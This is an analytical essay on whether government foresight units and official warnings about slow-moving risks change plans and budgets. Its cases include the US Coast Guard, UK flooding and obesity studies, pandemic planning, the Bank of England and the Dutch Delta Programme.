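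In 2020 researchers at the RAND Corporation examined how this work connected with the Coast Guard's plans and budgets. *The Coast Guard* (2022), a study by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports their main conclusion. Staff considered various documents when they drew up budgets, but none had a "robust connection" with Evergreen. Long-term concerns did not usually lead to specific actions or budget requests. Good timing was evidently not enough to change this, since the Coast Guard times its foresight report for the arrival of each new commandant, as the practitioner guidance advises.

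RAND's *Developing New Future Scenarios for the U.S. Coast Guard's Evergreen Strategic Foresight* was itself part of the Evergreen programme, and RAND researchers later designed a strategy game for it, so RAND was not a detached evaluator. However, its finding that the programme's foresight doesn't influence the budget is one of the more believable in the field, because a contractor has little to gain by telling a client this.

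Staff turnover is part of the explanation. *USCG Project Evergreen V* (Davenport, Ziegler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the U.S. Coast Guard typically moves its active-duty people every one to three years, and that nobody made a deliberate effort to publish Evergreen's work before the fifth round. Everyone who remembered a warning about the 2030s could easily have moved on by then. The Coast Guard considers Evergreen a success on many levels, but acknowledges that feeding polished strategy statements into the organisation "failed more often than succeeded".

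The CNAS study also gave eight Coast Guard strategy documents scores out of 15 for signs of strategic thinking. None scored above 3, while a Marine Corps planning document scored 15. This isn't very strong evidence, since one person did the scoring and chose the Marine Corps document because the Marines had just transformed themselves. The scores also measure how people write strategies, which may have little to do with what they spend.

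The state of the Coast Guard's buildings is stronger evidence. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found a backlog of at least $2.6 billion in repairs and construction. Buildings wear out slowly and visibly, and the service had been running scenario exercises for two decades by then. Congress shares responsibility because it sets the Coast Guard's budget, but the GAO also found that the service had not given Congress accurate information about its needs.

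*Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* (Scoblic, 2021) is more favourable to the programme than RAND's evaluation. Scoblic concludes that the exercises gave leaders a structure for thinking about the future and led them to think about it more. He argues that this also affected action in the present, and that even sceptics saw some value in the exercises. Most of this is indirect use. Scoblic also co-founded a consultancy that works on strategy, according to a podcast listing on Podbean, and he recommends a foresight board for the president. His findings don't really contradict RAND's, because a workshop can change how officers think without much changing the budget they submit.

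The best claim that foresight work was put to direct use concerns the Arctic. Government Executive reports that the Coast Guard gave the region more emphasis from 2005, after foresight work. The Coast Guard published an Arctic strategy in 2013, but in 2016 the GAO found that the Coast Guard could not tell whether its actions there were achieving anything, so even this example can't be traced to an outcome.

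Davenport and colleagues urged the Coast Guard in 2022 to invest in its infrastructure and technology. gCaptain's *Coast Guard Still Short on People and Ships* reports that the service received about $25 billion in 2025, including $4.4 billion for shore facilities and training and money for an estimated 17 icebreakers. This sequence does not show that foresight led to the funding, because years of pressure from auditors, or a Congress that wanted more ships for its own reasons, would explain it equally well.

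### The Government Accountability Office and Kela

The GAO launched its own foresight centre in 2017. The UK Government's *Strategic foresight in the US Government Accountability Office* (2024) presents the centre as a success. The School of International Futures wrote this case study for the Government Office for Science, so neither organisation was a neutral judge. The case study describes no method for judging impact and says that success is hard to measure.

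The case study lists uses of the centre's work, such as planning, technology assessment and auditing. The GAO drew on that work for its 2022–2027 strategic plan, but the case study doesn't identify anything in the plan that would otherwise have been different. Foresight staff also helped to produce a framework for holding government users of AI to account. Congress is the GAO's main customer, but the case study names no law or spending decision that Congress changed because of the centre.

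The master's thesis *How does foresight create impact?* (Oinonen, 2025) gives a better view of what foresight does inside an organisation. It is about Kela, an agency with 8,200 employees that runs much of Finland's social security. Kela has done systematic foresight since 2020, partly through "foresight cells", in which staff from different departments collect signs of change and write them up on cards. Oinonen interviewed 13 people who took part in the foresight process and sent a questionnaire to Kela's 11-member management team.

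Oinonen worked independently but in collaboration with Kela, whose foresight staff arranged the interviews and met her every week. One aim of her study was to validate the existing process. She sorted the interviews by the kinds of benefit people described. People mentioned concrete achievements in ten of the 13 interviews, a greater capacity for change in nine, better collaboration in nine, and personal benefits, such as time to explore interesting subjects, in eight.

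Most of the concrete achievements were products of the foresight process itself, including the cards, a "future radar" and a regular presentation to managers. One interviewee thought the cards were the only tangible result. When Oinonen asked about capacity for change in the organisation as a whole, nobody could give a specific example.

Some of the smaller examples are more persuasive. One team designed a customer questionnaire after its foresight work, and another anticipated a possible criminal case that later arose. One interviewee gave Kela's director general policy recommendations from a card for meetings with ministers. Foresight also helped staff prepare a proposal for a simpler social insurance model. These are plausible cases of direct use, although they rest on the memories of people who helped do the work. Oinonen concludes that foresight supports decisions at Kela but needs a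 stronger connection to how the agency makes its strategy.

### What counts as impact

| Organisation | Who evaluated it | How | Closest thing to direct use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of England | Its own evaluation office, reporting to the chair of Court | Interviews, surveys, observed meetings, ten years of papers | Scenarios for a policy committee to discuss |
| British government | MPs, after an internal review | Public questioning of officials and outside experts | A group of directors to take recommendations forward |
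| US Coast Guard | RAND, which also worked on the programme | Looked for links between foresight, plans and budgets | More emphasis on the Arctic from 2005 |
| Government Accountability Office | A foresight organisation, for a government foresight office | Descriptive case study | Material for its own strategic plan |
| Kela | A master's student working with the agency | 13 interviews and a management questionnaire | Recommendations passed on for ministerial meetings |

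The harshest judgements came from MPs and from RAND's researchers, who had looked at budgets. Judgements were more favourable where foresight staff and their colleagues supplied most of the evidence, and "impact" then usually meant that people had enjoyed the work, learned from it or had better conversations. Such evidence and such measures of impact are common well beyond these five organisations. *Strategic Foresight in the Federal Government*, a survey of 19 American agencies, relies on interviews with people involved in foresight. Before a briefing for senior leaders in 2025, the director of the U.S. Coast Guard's foresight programme told the Coast Guard's news service that "we are creating conversations" about what the service must do.

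Better conversations are an indirect use of foresight and have some value, but an organisation that already knows about a slow-moving risk has usually discussed it many times.

High satisfaction may even be a sign that a unit is doing its job badly. Outside practitioners told the Bank's evaluators that horizon scanning should explore topics decision-makers find uncomfortable, and challenge them more than it reassures them. A unit that does this well should sometimes annoy its readers, so if every senior reader is happy with it, it may have avoided telling any of them that an expensive policy is failing.

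### How to measure influence properly

A foresight unit could do much better by keeping a log of its warnings. On the day it issues one, it would write down what it expects to happen and by when, what a response would look like, who could act, and what that person already plans to do. The last entry matters most because it is the only easily obtained evidence of what would have happened without the unit. Someone from outside the unit would then check the minutes and budgets after one, three and five years.

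In a hypothetical example, an agency logs 60 warnings from its foresight unit over five years, and 85% of its managers say in a survey that the unit is useful. A reviewer finds that 18 of the warnings preceded a decision to deal with the risk. But ten of those actions were already in draft plans before the warning, and a new law required three more. That leaves five decisions, or about 8% of the warnings, that the unit may have changed. If only three of the five received any money, the figure falls to 5%. The unit could truthfully report the 85% survey result, the 18 decisions or the three funded decisions.

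Five decisions might still be well worth two salaries if one of them prevented a large loss, so the log should record what was at stake in each decision as well as the count. It should also list separately the warnings that the responsible person considered and rejected with reasons, since rejecting advice for good reasons is a proper way to use it. The reviewer should list important risks the unit missed. Otherwise staff could improve their score by issuing only warnings that somebody was about to act on anyway.

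The GAO could use its existing follow-up process to track the issues its foresight centre raises. It already follows up each audit recommendation and records whether the agency has carried it out. The CNAS study used these records to report that the Coast Guard had taken until 2021 to resolve workforce problems the auditors raised in 2016, and that it had implemented none of four recommendations from 2020 on a faulty data system. The Bank of England could add a log to the shared library it has promised, starting with its ten years of papers on AI.

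Even a good log can't fully separate the unit's influence from other influences. To do that, an organisation would need an experiment. It could randomly divide its less urgent warnings into two groups. Officials responsible for warnings in the first group would get a briefing and a follow-up meeting six months later, while those responsible for the second would get only a written note. If more warnings in the first group led to funded action, the briefing and meeting would be the likely reason.

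A single unit issues too few warnings to test this quickly. Suppose 20% of warnings sent as written notes lead to action, and briefings raise this to 40%, which would be a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the organisation would need about 80 warnings in each group. A unit that issues 15 a year would need nearly 11 years to issue that many. Ten such agencies using the same log could collect enough in little more than a year, though they would then have to wait for the budgets.

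## Which official warnings about slow threats led to action?

Records of what happened to warnings from Britain's Foresight programme are better than those for most foresight units. The government relaunched the programme in 2002 to produce large studies of single subjects, some looking 80 years ahead. *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008) examined what the government did with eight of these studies, using about 50 interviews, a survey and searches of official websites.

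In a review that the programme itself commissioned, Dunleavy and colleagues found that two of eight studies stood out, *Future Flooding* (2004) and *Tackling Obesities* (2007). For four of the others, on subjects such as brain science and online crime, they struggled to find any major effect on government. One researcher told them that the transport department had built the scenarios from another study into its planning, but they found nobody at the department who could confirm it. Only the flooding study had clearly affected a Treasury decision.

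The flooding and obesity studies came from the same unit under the same chief scientific adviser, Sir David King. Ministers welcomed both and quickly wrote strategies based on them. Comparing them therefore helps separate the effect of a warning's quality from the effect of the problem it describes.

### The flooding study

For *Future Flooding*, about 45 senior scientists combined expert judgement with a computer model of national flood risk. They built four scenarios with different amounts of climate change and economic growth. According to the Government Office for Science's *Foresight Project* (2011), they found that if policy and spending stayed as they were, annual losses would rise in every scenario by the 2080s, with increases ranging from less than £1 billion to about £27 billion. A mix of engineering and other measures could cut river and coastal damage in the worst case from £20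 billion a year to about £2 billion. To hold the risk at its present level, the country would have to spend an average of £1–2 billion a year on rivers and coasts over the next 50 years, compared with about £480 million in 2003–04.

Responsibility for the problem was clear. The environment department, Defra, sponsored the study, and its Environment Agency ran most flood defence in England. Foresight also published an action plan with an owner and a completion date for each activity.

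Policy followed quickly, with Defra consulting on a new flood strategy in autumn 2004. In the foreword to *Making space for water*, the UK Government's first response to that consultation, the minister credits both the study and recent floods. New planning rules discouraged building in flood-prone areas, and Parliament passed the Flood and Water Management Act in 2010.

Extra money for flood management came later. During the 2004 consultation, Ruth Davis of the bird charity RSPB complained that the government was "not putting anything into this", according to the trade news site edie. In 2007 the Treasury cited the study when it announced that flood spending would rise from £600 million in 2007–08 to £800 million in 2010–11, but severe floods had hit England that summer and may also have prompted the increase. Dunleavy and colleagues date a Treasury agreement on an extra £200 million to 2005,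 before those floods. That date would strengthen the case that the study influenced spending, but the spending totals in their report don't agree with one another.

The study team worked hard to keep the Treasury's support. In *From flood science to flood policy*, Penning-Rowsell, Evans and colleagues (2013) recall persuading officials that the extra cost was manageable and did not require a sudden jump in spending. One person told Dunleavy and colleagues that the team had deliberately presented the results confusingly to avoid alarming the Treasury. A government official said the true cost would probably be twice what the study had predicted. If both were right, the study secured its funding partly by making the cost look lower than it was.

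The findings also threatened hardly anyone. Civil engineers, researchers and flood officials all liked them, and Penning-Rowsell and colleagues explain why: "More flooding meant more budget!" Like the companies in an earlier section, Defra and the Environment Agency found a warning easiest to accept when the response expanded their operations.

### What happened to the flood risk?

Extra spending on flood defence does not prove that the risk fell. Penning-Rowsell and colleagues thought in 2013 that the study's effect on actual flood schemes was modest at best, because schemes take a long time to design and build. One person they consulted said that recent spending cuts had been made without regard to the study's funding recommendations. Funding later returned, and the Royal Geographical Society (RGS-IBG) lists £2.5 billion of capital funding for flood defences between 2015 and 2021.

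In December 2024 the Environment Agency estimated that 6.3 million properties in England were in areas at risk of flooding from rivers, the sea or heavy rain. The 2004 study had put the number in the whole UK at about two million. Most of the difference probably comes from better maps and a wider definition, so we can't tell from the two figures whether the country is safer. The government spent more, but we don't know how much damage the extra spending prevented.

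The study's advice on urban drainage was taken up more slowly. Heavy rain can overwhelm a town's drains even where there is no river nearby. Officials told Dunleavy and colleagues that this was one of several issues that had been "knocking around" for years. The remedies, which include ponds and paving that lets water through, are fairly well understood. However, councils, water companies, highway authorities and developers share responsibility for drains, and developers would have to pay for many of the improvements.

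The UK's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report* records that new national standards for sustainable drainage came out in June 2025, 21 years after the study. By then, ministers had still not brought into force in England the part of the 2010 Act that would require developers to get approval for their drainage.

The same study examined river defences and town drains, so differences between units or reports can't explain why action on river defences came faster. But its evidence on drains was weaker. The Association of British Insurers and an Environment Agency official both thought it had covered urban flooding too thinly, so divided ownership may explain only part of the delay on drains.

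### The obesity study

The Government Office for Science's *Tackling Obesities* forecast that 60% of men, 50% of women and about a quarter of children under 16 could be obese by 2050, and that the cost to society and business would reach £49.9 billion a year at 2007 prices. It warned that policies aimed only at individuals would be inadequate, and that adding more small schemes would not reverse the trend. It called for changes to food production, advertising, transport and town design, and predicted that the related diseases would take at least 30 years to decline.

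The departments for health, for children and schools, and for culture and sport sponsored the study. King directed it, and the minister for public health was its ministerial sponsor. In January 2008, three months after the study's publication, the government issued a £372 million strategy called *Healthy Weight, Healthy Lives*, which aimed to return the proportion of overweight and obese children to its 2000 level by 2020. Some of the study's lead researchers had chaired or guided the panels that advised on the strategy. The health department also paid about £784,000 a year for a new National Obesity Observatory to collect evidence.

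This was a success by the tests used so far, because officials used the study directly and a funded strategy followed. If the flood budget rose evenly between 2007–08 and 2010–11, the increase totalled about £400 million over those three years, close to the £372 million for obesity. A shortage of new money therefore doesn't explain why the two risks developed differently.

Figures from 2020, reported by the University of Cambridge, put obesity in England at 26% of men and 29% of women. Both rates are far below the projections for 2050. Men's obesity would have to rise by more than a percentage point a year for three decades to reach the projected 60%, so the forecast may have been too pessimistic. But obesity had not fallen, and the rates were far above the target the government set in 1992, which was 6% of men and 8% of women by 2005.

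### 689 policies

*Is Obesity Policy in England Fit for Purpose?* (Theis and White, 2021) found 14 official obesity strategies published between 1992 and 2020, containing 689 policies. Many policies appeared in several strategies, often with no mention that an earlier government had proposed them. Only one strategy drew on a formal, independent evaluation of the previous strategy.

Theis and White checked whether each policy had seven things that would help someone carry it out: a target population, a responsible person or body, a timetable, a cost or budget, a monitoring plan, supporting evidence, and an explanation of how the policy would work. Only 8% of the policies had all seven, and 29% had none. Only 9% gave a cost or budget.

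The strategy that drew most heavily on the Foresight study did badly on some of these points. Only 15 of its 72 policies named someone responsible, whereas nearly every policy in the three strategies of 2004 and 2005 did. Thirteen of the 72 gave a cost or budget, which is twice the average rate but still fewer than one in five.

| | All 14 strategies, 1992–2020 | *Healthy Weight, Healthy Lives*, 2008 |
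| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of policies | 689 | 72 |
| Named someone responsible | 71% | 21% |
| Had a timetable | 50% | 26% |
| Had a monitoring or evaluation plan | 24% | 22% |
| Gave a cost or budget | 9% | 18% |
| Restricted people's choices, for example by limiting advertising | 3% | 1% |

The last row matters most because the study had said that the government could not solve the problem by relying on individuals. Only one of the 72 policies restricted what people could buy or what companies could promote, and none used a tax. The largest group, 23 policies, offered people help or services that might make healthy choices easier. The government accepted the forecast and cited the study, but mostly did not follow its central advice.

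The 14 strategies included 312 policies that could directly affect what people ate or how active they were. Theis and White judged that 19% of these changed people's surroundings so that they needed to make little effort, for example by changing the recipes of unhealthy foods. Nearly two-thirds of that 19% were voluntary for companies, which leaves about 22 compulsory measures in 28 years.

Theis and White counted a new ministerial post and a tax on sugary drinks as one policy each, and one person did most of the coding. A policy with no budget in the strategy may have had one elsewhere, and they did not check which policies the government carried out. So although their figures show that the number of strategies is a poor measure of progress, they don't show that better-written policies would have reduced obesity.

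Companies could support the study without accepting every remedy. Tesco, which sat on the study's stakeholder group, told the Government Office for Science that the study's biggest effect was in showing that action was necessary, "rather than necessarily following specific policy recommendations". The reviewers said one limit on the study's effect was that policymakers had changed their views about how much individuals could do for themselves.

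### Would the government have acted anyway?

The government would probably have adopted a new flood strategy without the foresight study, but later. It had called for a more strategic approach in 1993, and serious floods in 1998 and 2000 had already worried the public. The Environment Agency had been modelling flood risk since 2001, and the study used much of the same data. One official told Dunleavy and colleagues that the study was "30 to 40 per cent significant" in the new strategy. Another said that without the study, "we would have eventually got round to it".

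Penning-Rowsell and colleagues similarly conclude that the study gave the change in policy legitimacy and momentum but did not create it. Three of the four had worked on the study, so this modest conclusion is more believable than praise would have been. They wrote to 23 people and received 15 replies, including one from Sir John Harman, who had chaired the Environment Agency. He thought the agency's reforms would have taken much longer without the study, and that the government would probably have rejected some of them, such as letting the sea reclaim parts of the coast.

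Even if the study only brought forward the £200 million increase in annual flood spending by two years, it would have added £400 million of flood defence that the country would not otherwise have had, which is surely many times what the study cost. Nobody knows whether the true figure was two years, five years or six months. Multiplying £200 million by "30 to 40 per cent" would not show the study's effect on spending, because the official was talking about the strategy and not the budget.

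The government had already published six obesity strategies and would almost certainly have written another without the study. That strategy might have been smaller and come later, but it would probably have contained much the same sort of policies. One senior official believed the study brought in some extra money but found its effect hard to separate from growing public concern about obesity. The study's indirect influence was substantial. Its map of the many causes of obesity changed how researchers and officials talked about the subject, and people in Canada and Australia also used the work.

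### Pandemic planning

Officially, a pandemic is an acute risk, but readiness for one declines slowly. Masks expire, plans go out of date and the people who rehearsed them change jobs. These problems are easy to leave for another year.

Pandemic influenza ranked at or near the top of the UK's National Risk Register from its first edition in 2008. The health department was responsible for planning, and the government published a pandemic strategy in 2011. Foresight had studied the detection of infectious diseases in 2006, which led to a handheld device for diagnosing diseases in plants and animals. Yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that its emergency planning had failed the public. The government accepted in its 2025 Resilience Action Plan that it had not been as prepared as it should have been.

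Officials knew that a pandemic was likely at some point and that coronaviruses were dangerous, so the warning was mostly not missed. In 2016 they ran an exercise about an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, and the exercise raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment.

Much of the trouble came from planning for the wrong scenario. The 2017 risk register estimated that pandemic flu could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in Britain, but that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, spread as widely as flu and killed more than 200,000. The 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a flu pandemic from spreading, so it dealt mainly with how to cope and gave ministers little help with containing a virus by testing, tracing and isolating people. A foresight unit should be able to help with this kind of error by checking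 the plan against several diseases.

Officials also left the existing plan unfinished. In October 2016 a national exercise called Cygnus simulated a severe flu outbreak and produced 22 recommendations. By June 2020, according to evidence given to the Inquiry, the government had completed eight. Some of the work had stopped because staff moved to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Those preparations took priority because the exit, unlike a pandemic, had a date, much as Ocasio's theory of attention predicts. A better forecast would not have fixed this, since the people concerned already agreed on what needed doing.

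It's hard to say which of these failures caused more deaths. Finishing the Cygnus work might have helped care homes and hospitals, but it was preparation for flu and would not have produced a mass testing system. A better scenario would have been little use if its recommendations had also been left unfinished, as 14 of Cygnus's were.

Since the Inquiry's first report, the government has set up a ministerial committee on resilience. In March 2026 a minister told MPs that the government had updated the Amber Book, its guide to managing crises, and was developing operational plans for catastrophic risks such as pandemics (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The UK Health Security Agency has also published a new assessment, which again ranks respiratory infections with pandemic potential as the greatest risk. But pandemics also ranked high before 2020. Better evidence of change would be a list of the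 recommendations from each new exercise, with the dates when each was funded and completed.

### An invasive mussel

A warning can lead to action more easily when somebody already has the job of acting on it. In 2014, Helen Roy and colleagues published a horizon scan of foreign species that might harm Britain's wildlife. Wintle and colleagues liken this kind of scan to a risk assessment because experts compare a set of specific threats.

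Five groups of specialists, covering plants, land invertebrates, freshwater invertebrates, vertebrates and sea life, considered 591 species that had not yet established themselves in the wild in Britain. They scored each species on how likely it was to arrive, settle and do damage, then met to agree a single ranking. They rated 93 species as at least a medium risk. The quagga mussel, a small freshwater shellfish from the Black Sea region, got the highest possible score on all three counts, and everyone agreed to rank it first. It filters out the plankton that other animals eat and clogs water pipes.

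That autumn the mussel turned up in the Wraysbury River, west of London. The Environment Agency surveyed the area to see how far it had spread, asked the public to report sightings, and urged anglers and boat owners to check, clean and dry their equipment. Britain already had an alert system for invasive species, so the agency did not have to work out who was responsible or write a new strategy.

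But the scan came only months before the mussel arrived and did not keep it out. There is no practical way to remove an established population from a connected river, so officials could only try to slow its spread. They would probably have recognised the danger without the scan, since the mussel had already spread through the Netherlands. The Asian hornet, which was also on the high-risk list, was easier to deal with. When it reached Gloucestershire in 2016, inspectors found the nest and destroyed it. This was cheap and they could start at once, though beekeepers had been watching for the hornet since its spread through France.

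### The Chronic Risks Analysis

In July 2025 the British government tried something more ambitious. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* was its first assessment devoted entirely to medium- and long-term risks. Its 26 risks fall into seven groups:

- Security: terrorism, organised crime and fraud.
- Technology: cyber attacks, end-to-end encryption, reliance on digital platforms, the dominance of a few technology companies, and AI.
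- Geopolitics: threats from other states and challenges to international institutions.
- Environment: climate change, loss of wildlife, pollution and competition for critical minerals.
- Society: demographic change, harm to vulnerable people, and false information.
- Biosecurity: resistance to antibiotics, diseases of animals, foodborne diseases, plant pests, engineered biology, and the collection of human biological data.
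- Economy: global supply chains, new financial systems and skills shortages.

Encryption is on the list, but the government says its analysis is still under review, so only 25 risks have a full entry.

Each entry sets out the current evidence, some possible futures, links to other risks and examples of what could help. The UK Government warns that these examples "may not represent current government policy". It also offers an exercise in which readers choose several risks, perhaps at random, write a short scenario combining them, and trace the consequences over 20 years. They then pick their three most important responses and consider what these would cost.

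The method has no stage at which a department accepts responsibility for a risk, a budget or a deadline. By contrast, the government plans through a lead department for every acute risk in its confidential National Security Risk Assessment. The introduction to the chronic risks says that "all of society needs to work together". That may be true of climate change or false information, but sharing responsibility so widely means that no particular person or department has to explain why a risk got worse.

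Many of the 26 risks have owners through other arrangements. The health department leads on antibiotic resistance, for example, and the Climate Change Act requires an assessment of climate risks every five years. The analysis did not need to assign an owner to each risk, but it could have named the existing ones in one extra line per entry. That would have shown which risks had no owner.

So far, most of the visible results are further publications and plans. The UK Government's (2026) implementation report on resilience describes a new edition of the National Risk Register and faster work on home defence, prompted by conflict in the Middle East and the country's dependence on global supply chains. That dependence was one of the 26 chronic risks, but the war probably did more than the analysis to speed up the work. Seventeen months is a short time to judge a document about risks that build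 up over decades. The government has promised another edition of the chronic risks analysis before the next general election, and that edition could at least report what each department did about the first.

According to Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan*, the minister who launched the analysis compared preparation to insurance, telling MPs that everyone knows they need it but "no one spends their whole income on it". That is a fair reason to leave some risks alone. But a household that decides against flood insurance knows what the policy would have cost, and for most of the 26 risks the analysis doesn't give ministers the cost of preparing.

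### Comparing the cases

| Risk | Owner | Measurable damage | Available remedy | Opposing interests | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| River and coastal flooding | Defra and the Environment Agency | Yes, in pounds and by place | Defences and planning rules | Few | New strategy, and £200 million a year more by 2010–11 |
| Urban drainage | Divided among several bodies | Yes, but the evidence was weaker | Ponds, better drains and paving | Developers would bear some costs | National standards 21 years later |
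| Obesity | Health department, with two others | Yes, but spread over decades | Disputed, and often restricts sales | Parts of the food industry | Eight more strategies by 2020, with no fall in obesity |
| Pandemic | Health department | Only estimates before it happens | Stockpiles, testing and rehearsals | Few, but other work was more urgent | A flu plan, with many improvements unfinished |
| Quagga mussel | Environment Agency and wildlife officials | Partly, through blocked pipes | Slowing its spread | Few | Surveys and public alerts |
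| The 26 chronic risks | None named in the method | Varies | Varies | Varies | An analysis, with a new edition promised |

Warnings most clearly changed spending in the case of river flooding, which had almost every advantage. Pandemic planning had an owner, a high ranking and no organised opponents, but the work was still not finished. For obesity, the health department could pay for advice and services from its own budget, but measures that restricted sales needed other departments and met resistance from companies. There are too few cases, and the advantages occurred together too often, to work out how much each one contributed.

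Another difference, which the table leaves out, is that floods kept reminding people of the problem, whereas obesity produces no such event. Carlisle flooded in January 2005, between the consultation on the new strategy and the government's first response, and much of England flooded in the summer before the Treasury announced its increase. A unit can have a costed proposal ready for the week after a flood, when the minister needs something to announce. For obesity it will need a different plan, perhaps a fixed date on which ministers must publish the figures and say what they will change. The Netherlands has gone further for flood defence and put the money into a dedicated fund.

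## Do legal duties and dedicated money work better than a unit alone?

England already had an agency, a budget and a minister responsible for river flooding when the foresight study appeared. Perhaps these produced most of the response, and the study got some of the credit. If so, a government worried about a slow risk should put its effort into a law or a fund, and treat a foresight unit as an optional extra. One way to test this is to look at an organisation that kept issuing warnings while its legal powers changed.

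### The Bank of England before and after 2008

In April 2007 the Bank of England warned in its regular report on financial stability that lenders and investors were taking more risk, which left the system more vulnerable to a sudden change in conditions. Four months later the money markets seized up, and in September savers queued outside branches of Northern Rock to withdraw their money. The Bank could do little about its warning because the government had moved bank supervision to the Financial Services Authority in 1998, and the Bank needed its main instrument, the interest rate, to control inflation.

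In June 2009 Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, complained that for financial stability the Bank had only its voice and some new powers to deal with failing banks. He compared it to "a church whose congregation attends weddings and burials but ignores the sermons in between" (reproduced in Corporate Law and Governance, 2009). King wanted more authority, so he had a reason to blame past failures on the lack of it. The Bank's warnings had also been fairly mild. Its April 2007 report still called the British financial system highly resilient, so the Bank might not have used full powers that spring even if it had had them.

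The Bank of England did get more powers. City AM's *Old Lady of Threadneedle Street enjoys comeback* describes King welcoming the transfer of responsibility for system-wide risks from the Financial Services Authority. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee first met in 2011 and gained its statutory powers in 2013. It can direct regulators to impose certain limits, for example on risky mortgages. On other matters it makes recommendations, and the regulators must either follow them or explain why they haven't.

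The committee also sets the countercyclical capital buffer, the clearest example of how analysis can become an obligation. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses. The buffer is extra capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. Staff give the committee figures on credit growth, household and company debt, and how banks would cope with a severe recession. The committee then sets the buffer as a percentage of each bank's risk-weighted UK lending. Banks normally have a year to meet an increase, while a cut takes effect at once. A bank that uses its buffers faces automatic limits on dividends.

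In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2025), the committee kept the buffer rate at 2%, which it considers neutral. Credit growth and debt were not much above their long-term averages. At that rate, a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted UK lending had to hold £2 billion for this buffer alone, whether or not its directors agreed with the analysis.

The committee can also use the same authority to ask for less capital. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* puts the committee's earlier benchmark for the whole banking system at about 14% of risk-weighted assets. In December 2025 the committee weighed the higher borrowing costs that come with more capital against the benefit of rarer and milder crises, and lowered the benchmark to about 13%. The Bank of England reaffirmed this in July 2026. For the same £100 billion bank, the benchmark falls from about £14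 billion to about £13 billion.

That November the committee announced changes that would cut large banks' requirements by about half a percentage point in normal times. According to Sözcü's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası'ndan piyasalara uyarı geldi* (2026), a Turkish press report, it did so while warning that several global weaknesses had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time, and it left the buffer at 2%. This may have been sensible, because British banks were strong and extra capital has a cost. But it shows that even a committee with all the powers it needs doesn't take precautions after every warning.

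Banks hold much more capital than they did in 2007, but the increase can't all be attributed to the committee, because the crisis also led to new international rules and frightened many bankers. The committee's July 2025 report allows a more useful comparison, between risks inside and outside the banks. Some of the risks it described were among hedge funds and private lenders that borrow heavily. Banks' exposures to such firms had grown to more than 20% of their total assets. The buffer doesn't directly cover these markets, so the Bank planned a discussion paper, more published data, a new emergency lending facility and further international work. The committee therefore set a binding requirement only where it had the power to, and its response to the other risks was mostly to start consultations. These markets are also newer and harder to measure, which may explain some of the difference.

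### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands has gone furthest in dedicating money to a slow-moving risk. In 2007 the government asked a temporary committee, led by the former minister Cees Veerman, how to protect the country as the sea rose. A year later the committee recommended a law, a fund and a commissioner, and the country has had all three since 2012. This system was not a response to a disaster, although a flood in 1953 had killed more than 1,800 people.

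The system works as a cycle:

1. The Delta Commissioner, a government official with a legal mandate, draws up a programme of measures each year with ministries, provinces, municipalities and the water boards that look after local dikes. The commissioner adds advice to the cabinet.
2. The cabinet has to say how it is taking account of that advice. An official note on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, traces this duty to the Water Act.
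3. On budget day in September, the cabinet sends parliament the programme together with the budget of the Delta Fund, which pays for the national share of the work.
4. The ministry and the water boards strengthen the dikes. By law, all the main flood defences must meet a set standard by 2050.
5. Every six years the partners check their strategies against new science. They are doing so in 2026, and all eight regions expect to have to change course.

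Many of the foresight units described earlier would benefit from steps two and three. A minister must read the advice, though they can still reject it, and it arrives before budget bids close.

The money is still short. The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* estimates that the measures between 2015 and 2050 will cost about €38 billion, give or take €4 billion, against an expected budget of about €29 billion. That leaves a gap of €5 billion to €13 billion. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2050, the central figure of €9 billion comes to €360 million a year, or about 17% of the €2.1 billion the fund has available in each of 2026 and 2027, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen.

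The main reason for the gap is that more dikes need strengthening than expected. According to ministerial answers collected by the Dutch political information service 1848, the first national assessment, finished in 2023, made the amount of work clearer, and projects have become slower and more expensive since 2014. The government has arranged for extra money between 2030 and 2036, and will decide in 2030 whether meeting the legal target requires still more. Co Verdaas, the current commissioner, wants a review of how to organise and finance the work, and argues that what has to be done is already becoming clear.

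The fund's protection also has limits. Veerman's committee wanted it to draw on loans and natural gas revenue, but most of its money comes from the water ministry's own budget, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen. A recent coalition's cuts to administrative costs also applied to the fund. But when dike work went faster than planned in 2025, the ministry moved €225 million from 2027 to 2026 to cover the resulting shortfall. The money stayed in the fund when it moved between years, which an ordinary department can't count on.

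The Delta Programme has three goals for 2050: flood protection, a secure supply of fresh water, and towns and countryside that can cope with heat, drought and downpours. The programme's estimate of progress is 82% for flood protection and about 10% for each of the other two, with a large margin of error. All three have the same commissioner and appear in the same annual programme, so a shortage of warnings can't explain the difference.

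Flood protection gets most of the dedicated money, and each main dike has a legal standard. For climate-resilient planning, the programme relies on everyone taking part and accepting responsibility, much like the British government's approach to its chronic risks. But the Dutch had been building dikes for centuries before the programme began, so the 82% isn't all due to the programme. Building dikes is also a more familiar problem than changing where people farm and build. The comparison supports the case for law and money but doesn't show how much of the gap they explain.

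### New Zealand's duty to write a briefing

New Zealand introduced a legal duty without any extra money. Its Public Service Act 2020 required the head of each government department to produce a long-term insights briefing at least once every three years. Department heads chose the subject independently of ministers and consulted the public twice. A briefing could set out the strengths and weaknesses of different policies but could not recommend one. A committee of MPs then examined it, and ministers did not have to reply.

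Menzies, Jackson and Boston (2024) studied the first round, in which departments completed 18 briefings, several jointly. Fourteen used some foresight method, but only four developed scenarios. Most avoided politically sensitive subjects, though the Treasury mentioned a capital gains tax. None focused on adapting to climate change. The transport ministry wrote about driverless cars, and the internal affairs department chose its topic largely for the chance to consult people through virtual reality.

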